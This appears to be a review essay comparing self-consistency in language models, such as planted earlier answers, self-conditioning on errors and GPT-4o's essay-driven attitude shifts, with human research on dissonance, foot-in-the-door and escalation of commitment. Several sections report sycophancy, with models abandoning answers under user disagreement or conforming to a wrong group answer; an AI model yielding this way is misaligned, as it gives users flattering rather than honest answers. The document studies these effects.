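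Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, ran into the same problem with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. For 17 of 18 pairs of questions, the model's probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and changing which label stood for which answer altered several of the conclusions. Human order effects are easier to interpret because the percentages count people, whereas a model's probabilities may be a poor guide to how varied its answers would be. In a 1997 Gallup poll that Kang describes, 50% of people rated Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first.

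### The same question a second time

People often hold to an answer when someone repeats the question. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether language models do the same, using 240 short moral cases and closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5. Most of the models answered without visible reasoning.

Huang and Zhang compared how often models switched away from an inserted earlier answer with a baseline, which was how often they would have switched if they had ignored it. Suppose a model calls an act wrong in 80% of fresh attempts, and the researchers insert "acceptable" as its earlier answer. If the model ignored the insertion, it would switch to "wrong" 80% of the time when asked again. When the inserted answer was the one a model gave less often, as in this example, the models switched 53% as often as the baseline, which would be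 about 42% of the time here. When the inserted answer came with reasons that the same model had generated, they switched only 37% to 40% as often as the baseline.

Attaching reasons to the answer a model already favored gave much less protection against a user who disagreed. When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, the reasons reduced the effect of the disagreement by an average of only 3 percentage points. An equally long claim to have thought carefully, with no argument, provided much of that protection. The length and form of the earlier text may therefore matter more than the quality of its reasoning.

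### When earlier answers contain mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied one form of self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes because its earlier outputs contain mistakes. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right. But the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

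Some of this decline would occur even if errors were independent, since a model that errs on 1% of steps has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. But accuracy on individual steps also fell as the task went on. Either the length of the text or the errors in it could have caused this, so the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added the right amount to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an earlier error did not automatically make later answers count as wrong.

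The more mistakes the history contained, the more new ones the models made. Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but size did not remove this effect. Models with over 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy fell as the researchers inserted more errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model continues whatever pattern is in its context window, which helps when a user has supplied correct examples but does harm when the pattern is the model's own mistakes. They also found self-conditioning in agents doing simulated household tasks, online shopping and web research.

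Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task rather than produce the most likely text. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning did not refer to previous answers, so the models may have treated each turn more independently.

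In further tests, models without this training still made more mistakes after a bad history, even when prompted to reason step by step. Telling models to check their own answers did not completely solve the problem, but removing the earlier history reduced it.

An earlier mistake can also persist because later steps build on it. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a series of records and number each one, with reasoning switched off. Left alone, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the number in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. When each later message began with the correct count, the model returned to the right number in all 20 runs, usually after one step.

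Qwen3-8B kept adding one to a false starting point. Its counting did not get worse, whereas the models in the running-total task became worse at adding. The reminder worked because Serval's program had kept the correct count, and an agent's software would need to do the same.

### Whether authorship matters

None of these experiments shows that a model's own earlier answers influence it more than the same answers from someone else would. Armstrong, for example, always placed the inserted answer in the model's turn, so a "Yes" from someone else might have had the same effect. Researchers have tested this by keeping the answer the same and changing who supposedly gave it.

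Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. After recording which position a model preferred, they presented the dilemma again and said that the model itself, the user or another AI had earlier chosen a different position. The model had never given that answer. The table shows how often three of the models then gave the planted position a higher probability than their original choice.

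| Model | Attributed to the model itself | Attributed to the user | Attributed to another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |

Authorship mattered much less in the other five models, most of which were newer. They adopted the planted position in 12% (GPT-5.4) to 42% (Qwen-3.7-Max) of cases when the prompt said it was their own. This was still 5 to 27 percentage points more often than when the prompt attributed the position to another AI. GPT-4o had the largest gap, so other findings about its self-consistency, such as its change of attitude after writing essays, may not carry over to newer models.

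The wording also made a difference. The planted position followed the words "Note that your previous answer was," and Wang and Koch tested four models with "Note that," "your" or both removed. They conclude that "your" produces the effect. The pooled results support this, but the models varied. GPT-4o adopted the planted position in 81% of cases with the full wording, 24% with "your" alone, 13% with "Note that" alone and 11% with neither. In Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone was enough to produce the effect. In GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, the wording made almost no difference.

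Wang and Koch also argue that a model defends a planted position once it has adopted it. When they presented an argument for the model's original choice, seven of the eight models kept between 26% and 47% of the positions they had adopted. This is weak evidence of commitment because the argument came in a separate request, which repeated the sentence about the planted position but contained no record that the model had accepted it. The sentence may have influenced the model again.

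*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to keep its first answer when that answer was visible. This tendency largely disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model.

The label can also make a model more likely to change its current answer when it is attached to an opposing argument. In *Who Flips?* (2026), researchers presented seven models with arguments against their answers. Telling a model that it had produced the argument in an earlier session raised the share of changed answers by an average of 7.1 percentage points, with some increase in every model.

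The effect also depends on what the model is asked to do with the text. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) reports that models rated an answer as slightly more reliable when the prompt attributed it to them. The label did not have the same effect on whether they were willing to correct a wrong answer.

Training affects how much a model's earlier answer influences its later ones. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 lines of development, ranging from early training to public release. In one of their cases, a person puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers inserted either "wrong" or "acceptable" as the model's verdict, added a neutral remark from the user, and asked for a verdict again.

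A model unaffected by the inserted verdict would depart from it half the time, averaged over the two versions. OLMo-3 7B departed from it 46% of the time at the end of its first stage of training, but only 22% of the time early in the next stage, when the training text began to include instructions.

Two versions of the model with different later training responded in opposite ways to an inserted verdict. When the question was repeated with no remark in between, the version trained to reason before answering became more likely to give the inserted verdict, and the ordinary assistant version became less likely to give it. Neither version reasoned before giving its verdict in this test. Training a model to reason therefore does not necessarily weaken the influence of its earlier answers, and the Qwen3 models in the running-total task may have escaped the effects of their earlier mistakes only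 because they actually reasoned at each turn.

Huang and Cai also retold the exchange as a story, either addressed to "you" or about someone named Alex. A user's opposing opinion moved post-trained models less in both stories than in an ordinary chat. Replacing "you" with "Alex" changed this effect by at most 20 percentage points. The chat format can therefore matter as well as the named author, so telling a model what it answered tests something different from placing that answer in its own turn.

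## People's consistency with their own past acts

In the experiments on language models, researchers could write an answer into a model's history and see whether later answers followed it. Psychologists can't do this with people, so they have participants perform an act, such as defending an opinion they reject or granting a small favor, and measure whether their attitudes or later behavior move in the same direction.

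### Dissonance, self-perception and the essay experiment

Leon Festinger proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, in *Cognitive Dissonance*, describe the experiment that made it famous, which Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. Participants did a boring task, and some then accepted money to tell the next participant that it was interesting. Those who received $1 came to think better of the task, while those who received $20 did not. Festinger argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie. People who had lied for $1 lacked that excuse and felt uncomfortable, he thought, so they relieved the discomfort by deciding that the task had been fairly interesting.

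Later researchers varied choice instead of money. In the usual version, a student who opposes higher tuition fees writes an essay in favor of them. The experimenter tells some students they are free to refuse (high choice) and simply tells others to write the essay (low choice). According to dissonance theory, high-choice students should feel more discomfort and end up less opposed to higher fees because, unlike low-choice students, they cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

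Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which he set out in 1967 and developed in 1972, makes the same prediction without assuming that people feel discomfort. A student who voluntarily wrote an essay supporting higher fees may infer that he has some sympathy for them, whereas he would learn little about his own views from an essay he was ordered to write. Bem thought people rely on such inferences especially when their feelings are weak or unclear.

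The basic result therefore cannot show which theory is right, so researchers had to look for situations in which the theories make different predictions. One is when people can blame their discomfort on something else. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper (1974) gave participants a harmless pill and told some of them that it would make them tense. These participants did not change their attitudes after freely writing the essay, presumably because they blamed the pill for their tension. Self-perception theory gives no reason why a pill should matter. Which theory applies may also depend on how far the essay is from the writer's own view. Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977) proposed that dissonance explains attitude change when people defend a position they reject, and that self-perception explains it when they defend a stronger version of one they already find acceptable. Both studies were small,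 with about ten people per group in the first and eight in the second.

A third possibility is that the essay writers persuade themselves. Someone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find some of them convincing. This doesn't require the writer to feel discomfort or infer anything about themselves, and it should happen whether or not they had a choice about writing the essay.

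### The multi-laboratory replication

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the essay experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, using materials in 14 languages. Their Registered Report is the largest dissonance experiment so far. They based it on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, in which 30 students wrote about banning alcohol on campus. The effect in the 1983 experiment was d = 2.40, far above the averages of 0.81 and 0.51 in two meta-analyses of such studies.

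Students in all but two of the laboratories read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees, and that a committee had already collected arguments against the rise and now needed arguments in favor. The other two laboratories used harder exams and classes at six in the morning instead. After reading the instructions, each student called over the experimenter, who told the low-choice students to begin. The experimenter reminded the high-choice students that taking part was completely up to them, asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. Students had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs.

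A third group also had a high degree of choice but wrote about other topics for future committees to look into. Most earlier studies lacked such a group, so they could test whether choice matters but not whether writing against one's own opinion does.

Afterwards everyone rated their agreement with the fee rise from 1 to 9. Nearly all the laboratories had asked the same question at least a week earlier, so the team could also measure how much each person's rating had changed. The team excluded some students, mainly because they had guessed the purpose or did not expect to be at the same university the following year, which left 3,822. The table shows the group averages.

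| Measure | For the rise, high choice | For the rise, low choice | Other topics, high choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Agreement with the rise afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in agreement | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

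High-choice students felt much freer to decline (d = 0.77), but this made no difference to their attitudes. The effect of choice on agreement was d = −0.03, with a plausible range from −0.10 to 0.04, and its effect on the change in agreement was 0.02. The results did not vary reliably between laboratories.

High-choice students who had written in favor of the rise did agree with it more than those who had written about other topics (d = 0.26), and had also moved further toward agreement (d = 0.31). However, they moved only from about 1.6 to 2.6 on the nine-point scale and were still firmly opposed. Students who had written about other topics moved about half as far, possibly because people who start near the bottom of a scale have little room to move except upward.

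The team also tested an old suspicion that earlier experiments had found an effect of choice because of which participants they excluded. Researchers usually discarded participants who refused to write the essay or argued the wrong side, which could remove around 20% of a group. The people most strongly opposed to a position are the most likely to refuse and the least likely to change their minds. If more of them drop out when refusing is easy, the high-choice group will look more persuaded than it is. In the replication, these exclusions would have removed 11% of the high-choice essay writers and 6% of the low-choice ones. Vaidis and colleagues kept them all in the main analysis, then repeated it without them, and choice had no reliable effect in either analysis.

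### What the replication means for the theories

The result is a problem for the version of dissonance theory that most researchers had adopted since the 1960s, in which choice was essential. It fits Festinger's original version better, since he held that inconsistency itself is uncomfortable. Students who argued against their own view reported more discomfort and conflict than the others, and Vaidis and colleagues take this as evidence against self-perception, which involves neither.

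That inference is weaker than it looks, because people can feel uncomfortable while writing something they disagree with and still change their attitude for another reason. If discomfort had caused the change, the students who felt most uncomfortable should have changed their attitudes most, but among high-choice essay writers, those who felt more uncomfortable or more conflicted were less favorable to the rise afterwards. Adjusting for these feelings should also have shrunk the gap between the essay writers and the neutral group, but the gap grew from 0.46 points to 0.51 after adjusting for discomfort and to 0.63 after adjusting for conflict. These analyses were exploratory, and the students reported their feelings only after their attitudes, by which time some may have relieved the discomfort. The students who most opposed the rise may also have found it hardest to write the essay and to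 change their minds.

Bem's theory also fits the results poorly, but for a different reason. It too predicts that people will learn more about themselves from an essay they chose to write than from one they were told to write. Self-persuasion is the simplest explanation that fits, because arguments can be convincing whoever asked for them. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, but another could do so by having some students read another student's arguments instead of writing their own.

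### Objections and replies

Several dissonance researchers objected that the low-choice students had too much choice. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), a reply from members of the replication team, describes the main criticisms. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that the low-choice students rated their freedom to decline near the middle of the scale. If moderate freedom is enough to produce dissonance, both groups would have felt it and changed their attitudes. Ethics rules may have added to the low-choice students' sense of freedom, since modern consent forms remind all participants that they can leave.

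Sleegers and colleagues collected ratings of perceived choice from earlier experiments and found that the low-choice ratings in their own experiment were unusually high. But nine earlier studies had even higher ones, and the researchers still interpreted their results as support for dissonance theory. This is only a partial answer, because the reply argues elsewhere that such studies were too small to trust. A better defense is that the high-choice and low-choice groups differed greatly in how free they felt. Unless the effect of choice reaches its maximum by the middle of the scale, a difference that large should have produced some difference in attitudes. Dissonance researchers have never agreed on whether the effect grows steadily with choice or appears only above a threshold.

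Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalyzed the data by how free each student reported feeling, regardless of group. Among students who had argued for the rise, only those who felt very free had changed their attitudes to match the essay. Dissonance theory predicts this, but the researchers had not randomly assigned how free students felt. Sleegers and colleagues suggest that students with strong opinions may have felt less free while writing and also been harder to persuade. They also note that the relationship was reversed in the neutral group, which dissonance theory does not explain.

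Critics also argued that, because the study ran during the pandemic, students might have attributed their discomfort to masks and safety rules. But that should also have suppressed the effect of writing the essay, which did appear. Critics also suggested that a short, unrelated task at the start had made the topic seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues reply that if such a task can remove the effect, the effect can hardly matter in everyday life, where people have almost always just been doing something else.

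The choice of experiment also drew criticism. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a post reproduced on the website QOSHE, the Harmon-Joneses ask why anyone would replicate a 1983 paper in which only one of two experiments had found the expected change in attitudes. They fairly question the team's judgment, but in doing so they also admit that the effect was unreliable in a paper that dissonance researchers had long cited as support.

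The reply's most damaging criticism concerns the older evidence. Sleegers and colleagues list 104 essay experiments in which researchers varied choice, with a median of 13.5 people per group. None of the earlier experiments was preregistered, and researchers had shared data from only two. With 14 people in each of two groups, the observed d must reach almost 0.8 to be statistically significant, so publication bias alone could account for much of the meta-analytic figure of 0.81.

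Sleegers and colleagues tested only one of the methods researchers use to study dissonance, and they do not claim to have disproved dissonance theory. Buttlar and colleagues mention induced hypocrisy, in which people publicly recommend a behavior and then recall their own failures to practice it. They also mention research on people who care about animals but eat meat, which has had some success in a registered replication.

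### The cult that predicted a flood

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, presented a case study of Festinger's theory a year before he published it. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, had told a small group of followers that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue them first. The researchers joined the group under false pretenses. According to their book, when neither the saucers nor the flood came, the believers announced that their goodness had averted the disaster, kept their faith and began seeking converts, which they had avoided before.

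*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that this account is largely false. The group had been seeking converts for months. Martin and her closest followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, had contacted flying-saucer clubs, written for magazines and planned a book. A magazine had printed Charles Laughead's letter about the prophecy in September 1954, although Festinger and his colleagues wrote that apparently nobody had published it.

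The researchers also influenced the group they were supposed to be observing. One of their assistants told the group that she had dreamed of a shining man who saved her from a flood, and Martin took this as independent confirmation. Riecken had so much standing in the group that Martin called him "Brother Henry." On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. He then told Charles Laughead that he was losing faith, and Laughead responded with a long speech about having given up too much to doubt. Riecken went back inside and said his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message saying that the flood had been called off only after this, and it became the book's main evidence of renewed belief.

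The group soon dissolved. Martin told the editor of a flying-saucer magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She later led a new group of followers, who compiled 24 volumes of her teachings without defending the prophecy in any of them.

Kelly's evidence that the group sought converts in the spring and summer of 1954 directly contradicts the book. But some of the notes Kelly quotes about organized recruiting date from December 18 and 19, after the saucers had failed to arrive once, so Festinger could have counted them in his favor. There is also no record that either of the Laugheads recanted, and all three leaders went on believing in messages from space. In any case, a single group in which many of those present were secretly researchers could not have established a general law. Kelly notes that later observers of other failed prophecies mostly did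 not see the surge in recruitment that the book describes.

In their 2026 post, the Harmon-Joneses reply that the book only suggested the theory, which later experiments tested. They add that Festinger never claimed that people always cling to a disproved belief, or that those who do cling to it forever. They cite a 1975 experiment in which Christians who accepted as true an article denying that Jesus was the son of God afterwards reported a stronger belief in his divinity.

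*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a later commentary on the replication, connects the archival findings with research on military conscription and fraternity hazing. It reports that people who went through these experiences did not come to justify them in the way dissonance theory suggests, and that hazing did not predict greater solidarity. The hazing evidence is more relevant because students choose to join fraternities and so have a reason to persuade themselves that the ordeal was worthwhile. Conscripts have no choice, so the standard version of the theory predicts little change in their attitudes.

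### Small favors and hidden costs

Signing a petition for safe driving doesn't conflict with most people's beliefs, so it should cause no dissonance, but it might still change how they see themselves. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one, known as the foot-in-the-door effect.

In their first experiment, a caller telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about the household soaps they used. Three days later he called again to ask whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards and listing their household products. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who received only the second call. The caller had asked a third group whether they would answer questions but then asked them none. Of these women,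 33% later agreed to the visit, which was not reliably more than 22%.

In the second experiment, the large request was to put a big, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" on the front lawn. Of the people who had received no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a small safe-driving sign two weeks earlier. Among those who had signed a petition to keep California beautiful, 47% agreed, although the petition involved a different cause and a different kind of act. Someone else made the second request, so the effect did not depend on facing the same person again. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who have done a favor start to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things.

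These results correspond to a d of about 0.8 for the household visit and 1.7 for the matching sign, using the same conversion as for the field trials of planning. Later studies found much smaller effects. Arthur Beaman and colleagues (1983) concluded from a meta-analysis that the effect was small and that nearly half the studies had found no effect or the opposite effect. James Dillard and colleagues (1984) also found a small effect, even under favorable conditions.

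Jerry Burger's 1999 review helps to explain the inconsistency. Burger argued that several processes are at work and that some reduce compliance. A first favor may change how people see themselves, particularly if they actually carry it out and someone calls them helpful. But if the same person returns at once with a bigger request, people may feel they have already done their share or that someone is taking advantage of them. Self-perception is therefore only part of the explanation, and few studies have measured whether people's views of themselves changed.

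Low-balling also begins with an easy agreement, but the request stays the same and becomes more demanding after the person has agreed. A car dealer, for example, might agree on a price and then tell the buyer that it did not include some essential part. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1978) asked students by phone to take part in a psychology experiment. When the caller mentioned at the start that it would begin at seven in the morning, 31% agreed and 24% turned up. When the caller mentioned the time only after they had agreed, 56% still agreed and 53% turned up.

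Burger and Caputo's 2015 meta-analysis concluded that low-balling reliably increases compliance, but why it works is less clear. Cialdini's team thought people become committed to the action they have agreed to. Burger and Richard Petty (1981) found the technique worked when the same person revealed the request's full demands, but not when a different person made the more demanding request. This suggests that people feel they owe something to the person they said yes to, which is closer to keeping a promise than to being consistent with oneself.

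### Persisting with a failing choice

People sometimes put more money or effort into a project because it is going badly. Barry Staw (1976) called this escalation of commitment and proposed that people do it to justify their original decision, much as Festinger's participants persuaded themselves that a dull task was interesting.

Staw asked 240 business students to play a company executive. Half decided which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development. The other half learned that an earlier executive had made that decision. All the students then saw how the chosen division had performed over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had made a choice that turned out badly gave that division about $13 million on average. In the other three groups, the division had done well, an earlier executive had chosen it, or both,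 and students gave it about $8 million to $9.5 million on average.

The result fits self-justification, but the students who chose a division may instead have invested more because they were more optimistic about it. They had reasons for their choice that one bad run may not have overturned, while students who inherited the choice had no such reasons. Investing more was also not obviously a mistake, since a struggling division may be the one that most needs research money.

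Later results have been mixed. In an experiment with several rounds of investment, Staw and Frederick Fox (1977) found that the extra spending by responsible students faded after the first round. J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues (1993) adapted the task to marketing decisions, tried it in several countries and found no escalation. In a meta-analysis of several decades of research, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues (2012) found that responsibility for the original decision was associated with greater escalation. There were many other influences, including how much people had already spent and features of the project and the organization. Escalation in real companies may therefore result as much from contracts, office politics and fear of losing face as from a private wish to be consistent.

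### When a good act loosens later conduct

The foot-in-the-door effect implies that someone who has done one good deed will be more willing to do another. Research on moral licensing predicts the opposite, because people who have done a good deed feel they have earned the right to behave worse. In an early demonstration, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001) gave students a chance to reject openly sexist statements. Those who did were later more willing to say that a stereotypically male job would suit a man better.

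Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues (2009) asked people to write a short story about themselves using supplied words, then invited them to give to charity. People whose words were flattering, such as "generous" and "kind," gave an average of $1.07. Those with neutral words gave $2.71, and those with unflattering words gave $5.30. Irene Blanken and colleagues (2014) later tried three times to replicate this line of work, once with more than 900 participants, and did not find the effect.

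The following year, Blanken and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 91 studies that found an average effect of d = 0.31. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott (2019) reanalyzed those studies with two corrections for publication bias. One gave an estimate of 0.18 and the other −0.05, so the true average could be small or zero.

Licensing and consistency could both be real if they occur under different conditions. Paul Conway and Johanna Peetz (2012) found that people who recalled a good deed from the distant past, which tends to make them think about their values, then acted more generously, while people who recalled a recent one acted less generously. Explanations of this kind are plausible, but a researcher who expects a good deed to lead either to more good deeds or to fewer can explain almost any result afterwards. Such a condition is therefore convincing only if the researcher specified it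 in advance and others have found the same pattern.

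## Attitude shifts and persistence with failing choices in language models

In the multi-laboratory replication, students moved slightly toward the position they had argued for, whether or not they were free to refuse. In a similar experiment on GPT-4o, the model's ratings shifted substantially toward the position in its essays, and more so when the prompt offered a choice.

### GPT-4o's essays about Vladimir Putin

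Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested whether GPT-4o would change its ratings of Vladimir Putin after writing about him. In their first study, they used the ChatGPT website to generate 50 essays in favor of Putin, 50 against him, and 50 about the normal distribution as a control. They told the model that it could freely choose either side, but that they already had more essays on one side and would find an essay on the other side more useful. Dissonance researchers often use similar wording to give people a sense of choice.

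After each essay, the researchers told the model that the next task was unrelated and that it should rely on its broad knowledge of Putin instead of the essay. They hoped this would stop it from rating him highly just to please people who had asked for a favorable essay. The model then rated his leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision on seven-point scales, each in a separate branch of the conversation so that one rating could not influence another. Compared with the control group, ratings were higher after favorable essays (d = 2.16) and lower after critical ones (d = 1.80).

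The second study, with 900 conversations, tested whether choice mattered. Half the prompts offered a choice as before, and half ordered the model to write one kind of essay. Each combination of essay and wording had 150 conversations. The ratings below are in standard deviations from the overall average.

| Essay | Rating after an order | Rating after a choice | Shift from control after an order (d) | Shift from control after a choice (d) |
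|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 | 1.37 | 1.83 |

Offering a choice increased the shift by a similar amount in both directions, 0.29 for favorable essays and 0.27 for critical ones. The gap between the two kinds of essay was 1.76 after an order and 2.32 after a choice, so about three quarters of it did not depend on the choice.

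These effect sizes are not comparable with those from human experiments, although Lehr and colleagues emphasize how much larger they are. In a human experiment, d divides the shift by how much people differ from one another, whereas here it divides the shift by how much one model's answers vary between conversations. If that variation is small, even a modest shift on a seven-point scale produces a very large d.

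The effect of choice hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the essays and how positive they were, using Claude 3.5's ratings of all 600 Putin essays. They checked this because a model could write more persuasively when the prompt offers it a choice, and better essays might then have explained the effect.

Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of human selfhood. They reason that choice matters to people because people treat a chosen act as their own, so a system that responds to choice must have something that functions as a self. They don't claim that the model is conscious, and they think it most likely mimics a pattern it learned from human language.

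The human replication weakens the first step of this argument. Choice did not affect the students' attitudes, so GPT-4o behaved more as textbooks say people do than as people did in the largest experiment. Its training text presumably included many descriptions of the classic studies, and it may have learned from them how participants are supposed to respond.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, reports a similar effect with another famous experiment, Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which a group of actors all give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt presented the task as routine, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Naming the experiment made almost no difference to two Llama models.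 Lehr and colleagues never named their experiment in the prompt, so GPT-4o would have had to recognize it from the wording.

However, familiarity with the literature does not always produce the effect. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) put simulated participants through three classic experiments, including Festinger and Carlsmith's boring-task experiment. Some followed rules based on dissonance, self-perception or a related theory. A minimal version of the participants, without such rules, showed no attitude change in any condition.

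### The dispute over the context window

Lehr and colleagues considered the simpler explanation that a favorable essay in the context window makes favorable text more likely afterwards. They accepted that this might explain part of the shift but argued that it could not explain why choice mattered.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, replied that the context window is not a rival explanation, because a model produces all its responses in a conversation by processing the text in that window, including the words offering a choice. Small changes in wording or formatting can greatly alter a model's output, so a response to the phrase "freely choose" need not involve a self.

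They also repeated the first study three times, once through the chat website, once through the developer interface, and once with the whole exchange in a single message that labeled each part as the model's or the user's. In each repetition, GPT-4o either wrote the essay or received one in the user's message. The ratings shifted toward the essay in every condition, even when the user had supplied all the text.

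This is good evidence that the basic shift does not require the model to have written anything. But Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice, so their experiments do not directly test the finding on which the claim of selfhood rests. They also go too far in denying that a model meaningfully distinguishes its own text from a user's, because a shift that appears in every condition can still be larger in some. In Wang and Koch's experiment, GPT-4o adopted a planted position about twice as often when the prompt attributed it to the model as when it attributed it to the user.

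Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, answered that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and that new data invalidated their critics' evidence. The word "dissonance" is open to question. The preprint's title used "cognitive consistency," which became "cognitive dissonance" when *Kernels of Selfhood* appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Dissonance implies discomfort, and neither study measured anything like it. It also requires an essay that conflicts with the writer's view, and the researchers expected GPT-4o to hold fairly centrist views on Putin. If it did, self-perception theory would fit at least as well, since it applies mainly to weak attitudes.

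An experiment could separate the two accounts by keeping the essay fixed while varying whether the instruction before it offers a choice or gives an order, and whether the essay appears as the model's own or as the user's. If the model treats a chosen essay as its own act, offering a choice should increase the shift mainly when the essay appears as the model's own. If the model is only responding to the surrounding words, the increase should be about the same when the essay appears as the user's. Using the same essay throughout would also remove the need to adjust for essay quality.

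The prompts would need more careful wording than in the original study. There, the prompt that offered a choice also included a statement that one kind of essay would be more useful, while the prompt that ordered the essay did not, so either difference could have caused the larger shift. A third prompt could include information about which essay was needed without offering a choice. Even if choice had an effect only when the model wrote the essay itself, that effect could be a product of training.

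### Persisting with a failing investment

The students in Staw's study put more money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave the same task to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, in 2,000 trials. The table shows how much of the second investment of $20 million went to the division that had received the first.

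| Who chose the division | How it had done | o4-mini | Staw's students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same decision-maker | Badly | $4.7 million | About $13 million |
| The same decision-maker | Well | $14.4 million | $8–9.5 million |
| A predecessor | Badly | $5.2 million | $8–9.5 million |
| A predecessor | Well | $14.2 million | $8–9.5 million |

The model gave most of the money to whichever division had done well. After bad results, it gave the division it had first chosen slightly less than it did when a predecessor had made the choice, the opposite of what Staw found. This small difference may come from how the researchers emphasized responsibility. Staw had students write their names on the case materials, whereas the researchers told the model that senior management was watching and that its job depended on sound judgment. They left this warning out when a predecessor had made the choice.

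In the second study, o4-mini advised an executive who had made the first investment alone. When that investment had done badly, the model never supported a plan to put more into the same division, but it supported a plan to switch in only 13% of cases. When the investment had done well, the model supported switching away from the division in 86% of cases and staying with it in only 6%. This result is hard to reconcile with the first study, in which the model favored successful divisions.

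In the third study, two agents exchanged three rounds of messages about a division that had done badly after they had funded it. They escalated in 46% of trials when one agent decided and the other only advised, compared with 99% when they decided as equals. Barkett and colleagues suggest that discussion among equals can amplify poor decisions instead of correcting them. These results are uncertain, though, because the reported averages are inconsistent. One division received an average of 46% of the money in the first group and 99% in the second, which would make about 73% overall, but Barkett and colleagues report an overall average of 49%. They also didn't test an agent deliberating alone for three rounds, so the longer discussion might matter as much as the presence of an equal.

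Persistence was strongest in the fourth study. The prompt told o4-mini to play a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. His stock options depended on the division, and he was going through a divorce, paying for a child's college education and worried about his job. The model then had to divide $50 million between that division and a more successful one. It gave the declining division an average of 69%, and at least 60% in nearly every trial.

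This looks like strong escalation, but it does not test whether the model justifies its own past decisions, because the model had made none. The prompt described a man with a financial interest in the failing division, and the model might have favored that division because it was playing him convincingly. There was no comparison group without these pressures. The 2,000 trials are also less informative than they appear, since the reported spread implies that at least half of them ended in one of two allocations, 64.61% or 83.60%.

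Studies of sunk costs, or money already spent that can't be recovered, have mostly found little effect on models' choices. In the human baseline that Bose uses, past spending makes people about 35 percentage points more likely to continue with a project. Bose found no such effect in gpt-oss-120B, whether or not the prompt named the experiment, and cites a study by Pagliaro that found a weak or negligible effect in eight models.

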